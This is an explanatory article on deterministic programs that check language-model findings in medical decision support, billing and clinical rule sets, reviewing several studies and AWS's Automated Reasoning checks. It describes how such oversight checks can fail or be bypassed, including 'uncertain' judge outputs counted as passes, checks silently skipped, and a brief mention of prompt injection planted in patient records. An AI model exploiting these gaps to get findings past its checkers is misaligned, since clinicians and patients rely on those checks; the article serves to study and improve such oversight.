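# Deterministic checking of language model outputs in high-stakes decision support

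## What does it mean for a program to check a language model's finding?

Decision support is software that gives a professional an assessment of a case. In medicine, the user is a doctor, nurse or pharmacist and the case is one patient. *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* applies the term to everything from simple reminders to complex risk prediction. For much of its history, such software ran on rules that experts wrote by hand. Newer systems use a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce plausible continuations of its input. Such a model can read a whole patient record, including letters and notes, and describe in good English what seems to be wrong with the treatment.

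Deterministic checking is a way to use language models without having to trust their outputs. The model proposes findings, and a separate program tests each one against data it looks up itself, then returns a verdict. The program follows fixed rules and contains no language model. Researchers have tried versions of this on clinical summaries, radiology reports and medical bills.

The extra step is needed because a model's answer can read well and still be wrong. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, review patients' medicines using real records from one region of England's National Health Service. An experienced clinician then graded the reviews of 277 patients. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a real problem, but its entire review was right for only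 130 of the 277 (46.9%). To count as right, a review had to identify every issue and the remedy, or correctly conclude that nothing needed to be done.

For that figure, the clinician graded with the model's output on the screen, which probably made the grades more lenient. But the sample leaned towards complicated patients, the model dates from August 2025 and had no access to a drug reference, and the reviewers judged that over 90% of the failures would have caused mild harm or none. A rate from one task also doesn't carry over to others. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites rates of invented content from 1.47% to 61.6%.

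A study from Kenya shows more clearly how little the quality of a response's writing reveals about its safety. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 responses that GPT-4o gave to clinicians in 16 clinics in 2024. The physicians rated 1,459 responses adequate or better in communication and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115, so at least 105 of the potentially harmful responses were communicated adequately or better. Clinicians adopted 67 of the 115 in full or in part, though follow-up found no patient who came to harm.

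### From record to verdict

The language model in such a system is the *proposer*. It reads the record, which usually mixes *structured data* (entries in coded fields, such as laboratory values and prescriptions) with free text, and proposes a list of *findings*. A finding is a claim about the case that a reader could accept or reject independently of the others. "She takes metformin and her latest kidney result is below 30" is a finding, but "Her medicines need a review" is not, because nothing in a database would show it to be false.

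Findings must be in a fixed form because a program cannot test a paragraph of prose. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) uses four slots: an entity, an attribute, a value and a time. A sentence that reports two laboratory results becomes two findings, each with its own value and date. In that paper, a program fills the slots by matching phrases such as "started on" or "diagnosed with" in the model's prose. This phrase-matching can misread a sentence, so that the check runs on a claim the model never made. Normand and colleagues avoided this source of error by having the model produce structured output directly.

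A *deterministic checker* is a fixed program that returns the same verdict for the same inputs and uses no language model to reach it. It selects the rule that applies, fetches the data that the rule needs, and makes the comparison. The verdict is a function V(f, R, D) of the finding f, the rules R and the data D. Keeping f separate from D is important. The checker uses the finding to determine where to look, but it has to take the value under test from the record, because otherwise it would only be comparing the model's number with itself.

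V takes one of three values. *Confirmed* means that the check passed and the finding holds on the data. *Rejected* means that the check failed. *Undetermined* means that the checker could not complete a check, for want of a rule or of data. (A confirmed finding is usually bad news, since the thing confirmed is a problem with the patient's treatment.)

*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) gives a working example of most of this. Its program takes a bill and a fee catalogue and picks the catalogue release in force on the treatment date. It then looks up each claimed code, adds up the quantities, compares each sum with the permitted maximum, and searches for pairs of codes that exclude each other. Checking whether the doctor's notes describe the service requires interpreting language, so the system uses a language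 model for that part. The model must back any answer of "supported" or "contradicted" with an *evidence span*, a passage quoted word for word from the notes.

Hölter and colleagues designed the combined system to be *fail-closed*, meaning that a missing rule, missing data or a failed check can never produce a confirmation. In one of their test cases, the bill claimed a code that was not in the catalogue. The model qwen3:14b, handling the case alone, reported that no rule applied to the item but still passed the bill. When the program derived the outcome from the same gap, it returned "not evaluable". Across 36 synthetic cases, however, the combined system agreed with the reference answers more often than the model alone for two of the four models tested, and less often for the other two.

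Systems differ in how they classify claims. FEVER, a claim-verification scheme that Hölter and colleagues cite as related to their own, has three labels that closely match the three verdicts: supported, refuted, and not enough information. The radiology checker in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) is stricter with claims about the status of a report or event, and rejects any that have no defined check. That rule may be sensible for a program that decides whether an automated action goes ahead, but it would be misleading for warnings about patients, because "rejected" would cover both false warnings and untested ones.

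Some designs also use a language model for the final check. In *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026), fixed checks on arithmetic, units and permitted ranges come first. A *model judge*, a second language model that assesses the output of the first, then accepts the answer, sends it back for repair or abstains. Only the fixed checks in that design are deterministic, and final acceptance depends on the model judge's assessment.

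The idea of using a program to test proposed answers is older than language models. DENDRAL, a Stanford program from the 1960s, generated the molecular structures that might explain a chemical measurement and then tested each one (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993, *DENDRAL*). Rule-based medical programs such as MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections and recommended antibiotics (*The iOSC3 System*), date from the early 1970s. DENDRAL's builders could prove that their generator left out no structure that fitted the constraints, but nobody can prove anything similar about a language model reading a patient record.

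### An invented patient

Suppose a woman of 78 takes metformin for diabetes, warfarin to prevent blood clots, ibuprofen for pain and amoxicillin for an infection. Her latest blood tests show a potassium of 4.1 millimoles per litre and an eGFR of 24. The eGFR, or estimated glomerular filtration rate, estimates how many millilitres of fluid the kidneys filter per minute, scaled to a standard body size. A lower value means worse kidney function. Laboratories calculate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and details such as age and sex. *Metformin and Chronic Kidney Disease (CKD)*, from NIDDK, the US government's institute for kidney disease, describes eGFR as much more accurate than creatinine alone. A scanned letter in the woman's record mentions a penicillin allergy, but nobody has entered the allergy in the coded fields.

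The proposer reads all this and returns four findings, A to D. It misses a fifth problem, E. (A pharmacist might well raise others.)

| | Finding | What the checker has to go on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Metformin despite an eGFR below 30 | Metformin prescribed; eGFR 24; label limit of 30 | Confirmed |
| B | Potassium of 6.8 | Laboratory value of 4.1 | Rejected |
| C | Amoxicillin despite a penicillin allergy | Amoxicillin prescribed; no coded allergy entry | Undetermined (data missing) |
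| D | Fall risk outweighs the benefit of warfarin | No rule | Undetermined (no rule) |
| E | Warfarin together with ibuprofen | Both prescribed, but the proposer did not report it | None |

Finding A is the easy case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2016) required metformin labels to state that patients with an eGFR below 30 must not take the drug, and that doctors should stop it if a patient's eGFR later falls below 30. The danger is lactic acidosis, a build-up of lactic acid that can kill. The checker finds metformin on the prescription list and an eGFR of 24 in the laboratory data, and confirms the finding because 24 is less than 30.

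The checker needs no medical rule for finding B. The model's number, perhaps the result of misreading a line of the record, differs from the one in the laboratory field. Finding B also shows why the checker must fetch its own data. A potassium of 6.8 would be dangerously high, so a program that took this value from the finding and compared it with a safety limit would have confirmed an emergency that does not exist.

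Finding C may be the most important of the four, but the checker can't confirm or reject it. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, and a rule against giving it to an allergic patient takes one line to write. But the rule reads the coded allergy field, which is empty. That could mean that she has no allergy or that nobody entered it. Rejecting the finding would treat the missing entry as evidence of safety, while confirming it would require trusting the proposer's reading of the letter. The proposer could supply an evidence span from the letter, and a program could verify that the letter contains those words, but this would establish only what somebody once wrote.

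D poses a different problem, because more data would not help. Warfarin protects her from clots but makes a bleed after a fall more dangerous. No threshold can settle which should weigh more, because that depends on her history, her frailty and what she wants. Under the metformin label, a doctor should similarly assess the benefits and risks of continuing the drug when a patient's eGFR drops below 45. A program can check whether the eGFR is below 45 but cannot make that assessment. Language models also make mistakes on such questions. In the English study, 49 patients received standard guidance that took too little account of their circumstances. One was a frail woman of 80, for whom the model recommended restarting every heart medicine she had stopped nine months earlier.

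Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in someone who takes warfarin, so E is a real problem. Both drugs are in the coded prescription list and a rule for the pair would be simple, but the checker misses E because it runs only on what the proposer reports. A real problem that the proposer does not report is an *omission*. Normand and colleagues found 28 patients for whom every issue the model raised was correct but the clinician still found something it had missed. A checker that examined only those reviews could have confirmed every issue without finding the missing ones. The hospital could catch E by running its interaction rules over every prescription list, with no proposer involved. That is the older, rule-based kind of decision support, and it works for the pairs that somebody has listed. A checker's *coverage* is the share of relevant findings for which it has both a rule and the data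 to apply it.

### What "deterministic" guarantees

The program will give Finding A the same verdict tomorrow and on any other computer, as long as the finding, the rule and the data stay the same. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an architecture for machine-applied legal clauses. The architecture relies on this repeatability so that anyone can re-run a recorded decision and see whether the result matches the record.

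Language models offer nothing comparable in ordinary use. Normand and colleagues ran their system ten times on each patient's unchanged record and scored every review from 0 to 1. The best and worst reviews of the same patient lay 0.554 apart on average, and only 27 of 190 patients received highly consistent ones. (A model judge did the scoring. It was far steadier than the system under test, but its scores for the same patient also moved in some cases.)

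The guarantee therefore covers each verdict but not the list of findings. V(f, R, D) is fixed for a given f, but f comes from the proposer, and a second run over the same record might raise E and drop C. A hospital that advertised the whole system as deterministic would be overstating the guarantee.

A fixed rule can also be wrong, and then it is wrong every time. Until April 2016, the metformin label used creatinine limits. *Rates of Metformin Use in Stage 3b Chronic Kidney Disease* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) puts the old limit at an eGFR of roughly 60, so a checker built on that label would have confirmed a finding that a patient with an eGFR of 50 should not take the drug. The FDA then reviewed the evidence and changed the limit, which made about a million more people eligible, according to estimates reported by NIDDK. A program that nobody updated would keep confirming the old finding.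 Hölter and colleagues address this by treating the version of the rules as part of the input. In their invented catalogue, three blood draws exceed the limit in 2024 but are within it in 2025, so the correct verdict depends on the treatment date.

Some checking rules are too crude from the start. The English system flagged a 56-year-old woman for taking two strengths of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, and advised stopping one. Her doctor had prescribed both deliberately because no single tablet provides the 3.75 milligram dose. A fixed rule against duplicate prescriptions would have confirmed the model's mistake.

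The data can also be wrong. If the laboratory mixed up two blood samples and the 24 belongs to somebody else, the checker will still confirm finding A. Someone may have planted a false statement in the record, or an instruction for the proposer to follow (a *prompt injection*). Probably more often, the record just doesn't match the patient's actual situation. Normand and colleagues saw their model treat prescriptions as proof that patients were taking the drugs, even where other entries indicated otherwise, and a checker that looks only at the prescription table would make the same error.

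## What kinds of check can a program carry out?

The checks on the invented patient were simple. The program rejected a potassium of 6.8 by looking up the laboratory value, and it confirmed the metformin finding by comparing an eGFR with a limit. Other systems recompute figures, search documents for quotations, or use a solver, a program that can test a statement against a set of logical rules at once. Readers may take "confirmed" to mean more than any of these checks can prove.

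| Check | Input | Operation | What a pass proves | How a false finding can pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing a number | A reported figure and the numbers behind it | Repeat the calculation and compare | The figures agree with each other | The numbers behind it are wrong |
| Looking up a value | A claimed value and the record | Fetch the matching entry and compare | The record contains that value | The value belongs to another date |
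| Applying a rule | Coded data and a written rule | Evaluate the rule's conditions | The data meet the conditions | Somebody wrote the rule down wrongly |
| Matching a quotation | A quotation and its source document | Search the document for the same words | The document contains the words | The surrounding text changes their meaning |
| Using a solver | A statement in logical form and a set of rules | Search for a case that obeys the rules but makes the statement false | The statement follows from the rules | The logical form differs from what the text meant |

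### Recomputing a number

When a drug company reports a clinical trial to a regulator, its statisticians produce a long series of tables. Many cells have the form n (%), which gives the number of patients with some event and then that number as a percentage of the group. Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, cite published corrections of errors in briefing documents for the FDA's cancer drug advisers, including errors in arithmetic and denominators. Their program, PROVE, looks for such errors by redoing the calculations.

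PROVE checks a cell with count n in a group of N patients by recomputing 100n/N, applying the stated rounding rule and comparing the result with the printed percentage. For example, if 17 of 62 patients had nausea, the percentage is 27.419..., so in a table that rounds to one decimal place, "17 (27.4)" passes. "17 (24.7)", with two digits swapped, fails, and PROVE reports the expected and printed values with the cell's row and column. The rounding rule must be explicit because conventions differ. For instance, 1 patient out of 16 is 6.25%, which some software prints as 6.3 and some as 6.2.

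A pass proves only that the count, group size and percentage agree. If 19 patients had nausea and the company's software counted 17, "17 (27.4)" is wrong and still passes. In a large group, rounding also hides small errors, since 810 and 811 out of 3,000 both come to 27.0%. PROVE can catch some wrong counts by comparing related tables and the patient listings behind them, but not a mistake repeated consistently in all of them.

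PROVE searches the tables for errors without needing a model to flag suspect cells first. It classifies its rules by who wrote them and what executes them. Built-in validators, such as the percentage check, are Python code that runs directly on the extracted cells. The trial's sponsor can add rules by filling in a template, for example that the number of patients with a particular side effect cannot exceed the number with any side effect in the same category. The program maps each of these rules to existing code and records the rule's identifier.

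Rules written in natural language are checked differently. For example, a rule might require the footnotes on progression-free survival (the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse) to follow section 6.4 of the trial's analysis plan. A language model can fetch that section and suggest points to review, but a validator or a human reviewer has to decide whether the table is wrong. Otherwise, a reviewer could mistake the model's reading of the plan for an arithmetic result.

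To evaluate PROVE, Lu and colleagues simulated ten lung cancer trials and produced two full sets of tables for each, one clean and one with 15 inserted errors. When the row and column labels used the expected wording, every automated version of PROVE found every error and raised no false alarms. After the researchers reworded some labels without changing their meaning, the version that required exact labels found only 52.7% of the errors on average, and a version that tolerated small spelling differences found 58.8%. A version that used a language model, ChatGPT 5.2, to interpret the labels found 99.3%, missing one error across the ten trials.

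All the versions used the same arithmetic, so the gap came from how well they recognised what each number was. The language model therefore influences the verdict more than the phrase "deterministic validation" suggests. If it mistakes a row about treatment response for one about side effects, the program may divide by the wrong N or skip the check that would have caught the error. The model seems to have matched labels well on the simulated tables, where everything it helped to flag was a real error. But Lu and colleagues did not score the label matching separately, and they expect real tables with merged cells and important footnotes to need more work.

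The inserted errors also came from the classes that PROVE has rules for, so the 99.3% applies only to errors of those kinds. Seven biostatisticians each reviewed one of the packages and found 46.7% of the errors on average. But they had between 15 minutes and an hour, whereas companies normally have a second programmer reproduce the results independently. The comparison therefore doesn't show that PROVE beats ordinary quality control.

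### Looking up a value in the record

A lookup depends on finding the right entry. This is easy when the record has a coded field for the latest potassium level, and much harder when both the claim and the record are prose. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* describes a program that attempts the harder task for summaries of hospital stays. The program splits the summary and the patient's record into claims with the four slots described earlier, pairs each claim in the summary with the most similar one in the record, and tests whether both can be true.

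The program pairs claims using BioClinicalBERT and Sentence-BERT, neural networks that convert text into a list of numbers (a vector). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so the program can match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction" although they share no words. It scores each possible match by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and chooses the one with the highest score. These networks don't generate text, so the paper describes its checker as free of large language models. The pairing should also be repeatable as long as the networks stay fixed. But the only reason a reviewer will find for a pairing is a similarity score, whereas the reason for a failed percentage check is a sum that anyone can redo.

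The program runs simple tests on each pair. If the entity and attribute are the same but the value or unit differs, the claim fails, as when the summary gives a creatinine of 1.2 and the record gives 2.1. The program uses words such as "denies" and "ruled out" to detect whether one claim asserts what the other rejects. It also compares the order of events and looks for states that exclude each other, such as being on a ventilator and breathing room air unaided. Another rule requires a summary that mentions pneumonia to mention antibiotics, although an accurate summary of a viral pneumonia, which antibiotics don't treat, could fail this test. A final test looks for important events in the record that the summary leaves out, so this checker can detect some omissions.

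The paper reports results for 3,786 claims from 104 patient records. Of the claims that the program passed, 89.0% had support in the record. The other published figures imply that 2,842 of the 3,786 claims had support and 944 did not. The program passed 288 of the 944 unsupported claims, or about three in ten. It also failed 502 supported claims, which were 43% of everything it failed. Its overall accuracy was 79.1%, while a program that passed every claim would have scored 75.1% on the same set.

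The paper presents the 79.1% as the best result on this kind of task, just ahead of 78.6% for Claude 2, a language model from 2023, inside another checking system. Half a percentage point is a small lead over a model that old. I cautiously take the result to support a narrower claim, that fixed tests on prose can match an older language model while leaving a record of which test failed.

A claim can also pass a lookup with a value that is real but out of date. The published condition for the numerical test requires the entity and attribute to match, but not the time, although the paper's creatinine example assumes that both values come from the same moment. If a summary gives Monday's creatinine as Friday's, the program may pair it with Monday's entry and pass it. Pairing by similarity could make this error more likely, because an entry with the same number will often look like the best match.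 Querying the creatinine result by Friday's date would avoid the problem.

*DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes its data from database queries of this sort. One language model estimates the risk that a patient of a Taiwanese hospital will develop type 2 diabetes within a year, and another writes a report on any patient a clinician selects. Before the clinician sees the report, four deterministic checks compare it with the stored risk score, the values in the patient's record, the trends that a program has calculated, and the guideline passages that the system retrieved.

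The check on the risk score shows how little a lookup may prove. The stored score is itself the output of a language model, so a pass means only that the report copied the model's estimate correctly, not that the estimate is accurate. Given one patient who went on to develop diabetes and one who did not, the model ranked the first higher about 74% of the time, much the same as XGBoost, a standard statistical method, on the same data. About 12% of the patients it labelled high-risk developed diabetes within the year.

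Shueh and colleagues tested each of the four checks on three reports with an inserted error and three without. The checks caught all 12 errors and raised no false alarms. But 12 errors are very few. A checker that catches only 78% of such errors would still catch all 12 about one time in twenty. The team also created the errors itself and acknowledges that the test doesn't establish reliability in a clinic.

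### Applying a rule to coded data

A program can also apply medical rules to the values it looks up. DIASENTINEL has six such rules, with fixed thresholds for HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months), fasting glucose, body mass index, blood pressure and blood fats. For example, an HbA1c of 6.1% triggers a note that the value is in the prediabetes range. Another program compares the earliest and latest values from the past year and labels the trend, treating small changes as noise. The model that writes the report receives these notes and has instructions to copy the trend summary word for word, which makes an invented trend less likely.

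A pass proves that the coded values meet the conditions as someone wrote them, and people make mistakes when they turn a guideline into code. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a preprint on testing clinical rules, uses American guidance on severe high blood pressure in pregnancy as an example. A woman needs urgent treatment if her systolic pressure (the higher number) stays at 160 or above, or her diastolic pressure at 110 or above. If a programmer types "and" instead of "or", a woman with a persistent reading of 170/100 falls outside the rule, and the check would pass a finding that she needs no urgent treatment.

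Ordinary testing can easily miss this error. A tester who tries 175/115 and 120/80 gets the right answer both times, because the correct and incorrect rules differ only when one number is high and the other is not. With two conditions, a careful tester would probably think of that case. Real rule sets have many more conditions, and some of their errors appear only when several conditions are met at once.

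### Matching a quotation word for word

The program makes spaces and line breaks consistent in the quotation and the document, then searches the document for the quotation. A match proves that the words are in the document and that the model did not make them up. The billing system described earlier relies on quotations of this kind.

A matching phrase in the source doesn't prove that the source supports the finding. A program searching for "evidence of penicillin allergy" will find it in a letter that reads "there is no evidence of penicillin allergy". Requiring whole sentences would fix this example, but "Severe reaction to penicillin" could be a whole sentence under the heading "Family history", where it describes a relative's reaction. Somebody may also have planted the sentence in the source.

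Exact matching also produces false alarms, because models tend to tidy up what they quote. If the model corrects a typing error or shortens a sentence with an ellipsis, the search fails even though the letter supports the finding. Loosening the check to accept a quotation when, say, 90% of the words match would be dangerous in medicine, because dropping "not" from a twenty-word sentence leaves 95% of the words in place.

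A person or a model still has to judge whether a passage supports a claim, and DIASENTINEL uses a language model for this. Its deterministic check establishes whether a citation in the report corresponds to a passage that the system retrieved from the American Diabetes Association's guidelines. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which also writes the report, then assesses whether the passage supports the recommendation. A pass from this model judge is a different kind of evidence from a pass on the citation check, although both appear in the same panel on the clinician's screen.

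Shueh and colleagues gave the judge 20 claims that the guideline passages supported and 20 that they did not. It flagged 16 of the unsupported claims and none of the supported ones. For three of the four it missed, the judge's output was "uncertain", which the system records as a pass. Flagging "uncertain" outputs would have caught 19 of the 20, though it might also have caused some false alarms. The fourth missed claim had numbers in common with the passage, which apparently caused the error.

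The judge returned identical verdicts on all 40 claims in three runs, so it was repeatable under those settings, which is a fair point in its favour. But it also missed the same four claims each time, and no one can tell why by inspecting the model. DIASENTINEL displays the flags from both kinds of check beside the report without blocking anything, and the clinician accepts or overrides them.

### Testing a statement against a whole set of rules

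A solver can find errors such as the misplaced "and" without anyone having to think of the right test case. It takes a set of unknowns, such as a patient's age and test results, and the conditions they must meet. It then either finds values that meet all the conditions, proves that no such values exist, or returns "unknown" if it runs out of time. It can avoid trying every combination because one contradiction often rules out many of them. For example, if one condition requires an age above 21 days and another an age below 15 days, the conditions can't all be met, whatever the test results are.

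The solver can test a set of rules R by searching for a counterexample to a property P that should always hold. A counterexample is a case x where R(x) is true and P(x) is false. If the solver finds one, x describes a patient whose case a doctor can review on paper. If it proves that none exists, P holds for every case the variables can describe.

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* does this with Z3, a widely used solver, and the American guideline for feverish babies aged 8 to 60 days. Under that guideline, a baby must not go home with a high level of any of several markers, including the count of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The researchers left the neutrophil condition out of one version of the rules and used the solver to check whether a baby with a high marker could then be sent home. The solver found an example, a 22-day-old baby with a neutrophil count above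 4,000 per cubic millimetre and otherwise normal markers. For the correct version, it proved that none of the 1,696 combinations of age and markers would allow a baby with a high marker to go home.

The preprint's main experiment uses 832 synthetic rule sets, each with a safety property, and 612 violate that property. Some violations occur in a single visit, such as when a rule recommends a drug after a safety rule has excluded it. Others occur over a series of visits. For example, a doctor records that a patient needs help with housing, and a faulty rule closes the entry several visits later even though nobody has helped.

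| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220 safe rule sets) | Average time per rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 solver | 612 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 as a judge | 612 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B as a judge | 602 | 11 | 30.2 seconds |
| 1,000 random test cases | 569 | 0 | 0.004 seconds |

Random testing did worst on errors that need many conditions to coincide, finding only 56.5% of those that needed six. Three physicians reviewed a subset of 30 rule sets and, by majority vote, found 16 of its 20 violations. GPT-5.5 matched the solver exactly, which contradicted the study's advance prediction that the solver would find more violations than a language model.

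The researchers argue that the solver's advantage lies in the type of evidence it provides. The reason to believe GPT-5.5 when it judges a rule set safe is its record on other rule sets, whereas the solver proves its answer for the rule set in question. This distinction is real but made little practical difference in the experiment, because the rule sets were small enough for the researchers to establish the right answers by checking every case, which gives the same guarantee. The solver should be more useful for larger rule sets, where exhaustive search becomes impossible, though the preprint notes that the solver also needs more computation as rule sets grow. The researchers have not tested the method on a live clinical system.

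A proof also covers only the conditions that someone specified. A physician on the team wrote the safety properties, and if the physician had forgotten a marker in both the rules and the property, the solver would have proved the faulty rules safe. The program around the solver can contain mistakes too. During the study, the researchers found and fixed an error that had briefly made their program report a timeout as proof of safety.

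These tests concern rules, and the solver never receives a patient's record or a model's finding. A hospital could use the solver to examine a deterministic checker's rules before switching the checker on. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product that applies formal logic to individual answers from a language model. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a document such as a leave policy, and the service extracts variables and logical rules from it. Language models later translate each answer into the same variables so the service can test the answer against the rules.

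AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* gives the example of an employee who has worked full-time for two years and asks about parental leave. The translation produces premises (full-time, 24 months of service) and a claim (eligible for leave). If the policy grants leave to full-time staff after 12 months, the claim must be true whenever the policy and premises hold, so the result is "valid". An answer that she is not eligible would be "invalid", because it contradicts the policy. If she had not mentioned working full-time, the claim would be true in some cases and false in others, and the service would return "satisfiable", a sign that the answer leaves out a condition. Contradictory premises or rules give "impossible". The remaining results mean the service reached no logical verdict because the translation was ambiguous, the problem was too complex, or nothing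 in the text matched the policy's variables.

Only the logical step is deterministic in the sense used here. If the model translates "two years, mostly part-time" as full-time, the service's proof can be valid and its conclusion still wrong for the actual employee. AWS partly guards against this with a confidence threshold that the customer sets. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains that a translation below the threshold produces an "ambiguous" result instead of a verdict. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a tool that rewrites the descriptions of variables to make such results less common. Fewer ambiguous results would make the service more convenient, but wouldn't by themselves show that the translations had become more accurate.

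The marketing does not clearly separate the two steps. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses and promises "provable assurance" in the same sentence. A valid proof has no error rate, so the errors presumably come from translation or from the extracted rules. The 99% is AWS's own figure and describes the best case.

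According to AWS's documentation, a "valid" result covers only the parts of an answer that the policy's variables can express. In AWS's example, a student claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note, and the service might call the claim valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. The service works only in US English, can time out on exponents and irrational numbers, and does not protect against prompt injection. It reports results but does not block answers, so the customer's software has to decide what to do with an invalid one. If nothing in an answer matches the policy, AWS suggests serving the answer without this check or using other filters.

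The check can also fail to run. In two of the three ways of calling the service, the customer has to mark the text that needs checking. If the marks are missing, the service skips the logical check, returns the model's answer as usual and raises no error. The only sign is a usage counter that reads zero, and AWS tells customers to look at it.

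## What should happen to a finding that can be neither confirmed nor rejected?

Two of the invented patient's four findings came back undetermined. The checker had no coded allergy entry to settle the amoxicillin warning, and no rule for weighing the risk of falls against the risk of blood clots. A fail-closed system cannot show either finding as confirmed, so the hospital has to decide whether to suppress them, show them marked as unchecked, send them to a pharmacist, or ask a second language model.

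A fail-closed design guards against confirming a finding without a check, but not against discarding a correct one. If a program can't confirm that an item on a bill is legitimate, it withholds approval, which usually just delays payment. But if it can't confirm a penicillin allergy warning and the hospital's software then drops the warning, the patient may be given amoxicillin.

### A billing system that abstains

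The billing system of Hölter and colleagues shows in detail how undetermined results arise. It processes a bill in five steps.

1. The program picks the catalogue release for the treatment date. Unless exactly one release fits, it stops there and never calls the language model.
2. It checks the codes, quantities and exclusions against that release. Because it adds up quantities across lines, it catches a test bill that splits three wound treatments over two lines when the maximum is two.
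3. For each item that has a catalogue entry, the model receives the notes, the code, the quantity, and the catalogue's description and documentation requirements. It answers that the notes support the item, that they contradict it, or that required information is missing.
4. The program discards every evidence span that does not occur word for word in the notes. If an answer of "supported" or "contradicted" has no span left, the program replaces it with "incomplete". An answer of "missing" needs no span, since nobody can quote words that aren't there.
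5. The program derives one outcome for the whole bill by taking the first row of this table that applies.

| Outcome | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Not supported | An exceeded maximum, an exclusion, or a contradiction in the notes |
| Not evaluable | No single valid release, an unknown code, or an incomplete assessment |
| Insufficient documentation | A required detail is missing from the notes |
| Supported | None of the above |

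"Insufficient documentation" and "not evaluable" both mean that a finding is undetermined, but they call for different responses. If the notes don't state how long an infusion lasted, somebody can ask the doctor. If the catalogue has no entry for a code, somebody has to correct the code or the catalogue. With a single "undetermined" label, the reviewer would have to work out which of these had happened.

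One of the test bills, dated 15 January 2024, claims a symptom-related examination and an injection into a muscle. It passes the rule checks because the 2024 release, which applies on that date, allows one such examination and three injections and does not exclude billing them together. The notes support the injection but expressly state that the doctor did not carry out a symptom-related examination. A contradiction comes first in the order of precedence, so the result for the bill should be "not supported".

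With gemma4:31b, the bill came out as "not evaluable". The model correctly answered that the notes contradicted the examination, but it supplied no quotation, so the program replaced the answer with "incomplete". In a variant of the experiment without the documentation requirements, the same model gave the same answer and quoted the right sentence, and the bill got the right outcome.

### What the test found

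Hölter and colleagues tested the system on 36 short German cases with an invented catalogue. Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, drafted the cases, and two of the researchers curated them. Nine of the bills should have passed and 27 should not have. The researchers ran four models locally, each once inside the system and once alone. A model working alone received the whole bill and the whole catalogue in one request and decided everything itself. A false acceptance is a bill marked "supported" that should not have been.

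| Model | Correct outcomes of 36, in the system | Correct outcomes of 36, alone | False acceptances, in the system | False acceptances, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4:31b | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| medgemma:27b | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| qwen3:14b | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| qwen3:4b | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

The main evidence for the system comes from medgemma:27b, a version of Google's Gemma adapted to medicine. Alone, it accepted 14 of the 27 bad bills, and inside the system it accepted five. Those five can't have broken a catalogue rule, because the program catches such violations without the model. In each of them, the model must have marked every item as supported and quoted words that were in the notes, so the fail-closed design had no grounds for rejecting the bill.

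The system made gemma4:31b's results worse, reducing correct outcomes from 35 to 28, and had no measurable benefit. The model accepted no bad bills in either arrangement. All eight errors were cautious ones, in which the system held back a good bill or stopped a bad one for the wrong reason. Across the four models, the design had no consistent advantage, which is also what the researchers conclude.

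With numbers this small, a system that wrongly accepted one bad bill in ten would still make no mistakes on 27 bad bills about 6% of the time. The comparison also changed several things at once, including how much of the bill the model saw in each request. The catalogue had only 28 entries over its two releases, so a model working alone could easily read all of it. A real fee schedule is far longer, which might favour the system, but nobody tested that here.

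Across the full system and the variant without documentation requirements, the requirement for quotations changed 21 item judgements to "incomplete", of which 19 had been correct and two wrong. It is also a weak filter, since a single-letter quotation passes if that letter appears in the notes. Asking the model again for the missing quotation might be a simple repair. The system already retries once after a timeout or a malformed answer, but not after a missing quotation.

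Even so, a quotation shows the reviewer where to start reading, which a bare "contradicted" would not. The quotation requirement therefore has some value that a count of correct outcomes doesn't capture, though Hölter and colleagues have not yet tested whether it helps human reviewers.

Telling the models what the notes had to contain helped more clearly with recognising missing information. The four models together did this in 44 of 56 judgements with the requirements, against 29 without them. But gemma4:31b and qwen3:4b got more whole bills right without the requirements. The researchers suspect that the wording of the requirements was responsible. The entry for wound care lists "small, superficial, uncomplicated", so a strict reader could decide that a note describing a "small uncomplicated wound" is missing information because it doesn't say "superficial". More explicit requirements can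 therefore produce more abstentions unless somebody also states which details are essential.

### What each option costs

The four options trade missed problems against reviewers' time. To compare them using invented figures, suppose a hospital's checker leaves 1,000 findings undetermined in a month, and 200 of them are real problems. A pharmacist needs three minutes to settle each finding, and a second model would forward 90% of the real problems and 30% of the false findings.

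| Option | Real problems missed | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress | 200 | None |
| Show, marked as unchecked | Anywhere from 0 to 200, depending on how clinicians read them | Under 2 hours at five seconds each, 50 hours at three minutes each |
| Send all to a pharmacist | Only those the pharmacist misjudges | 50 hours |
| Let a second model filter them for the pharmacist | 20, plus those the pharmacist misjudges | 21 hours |

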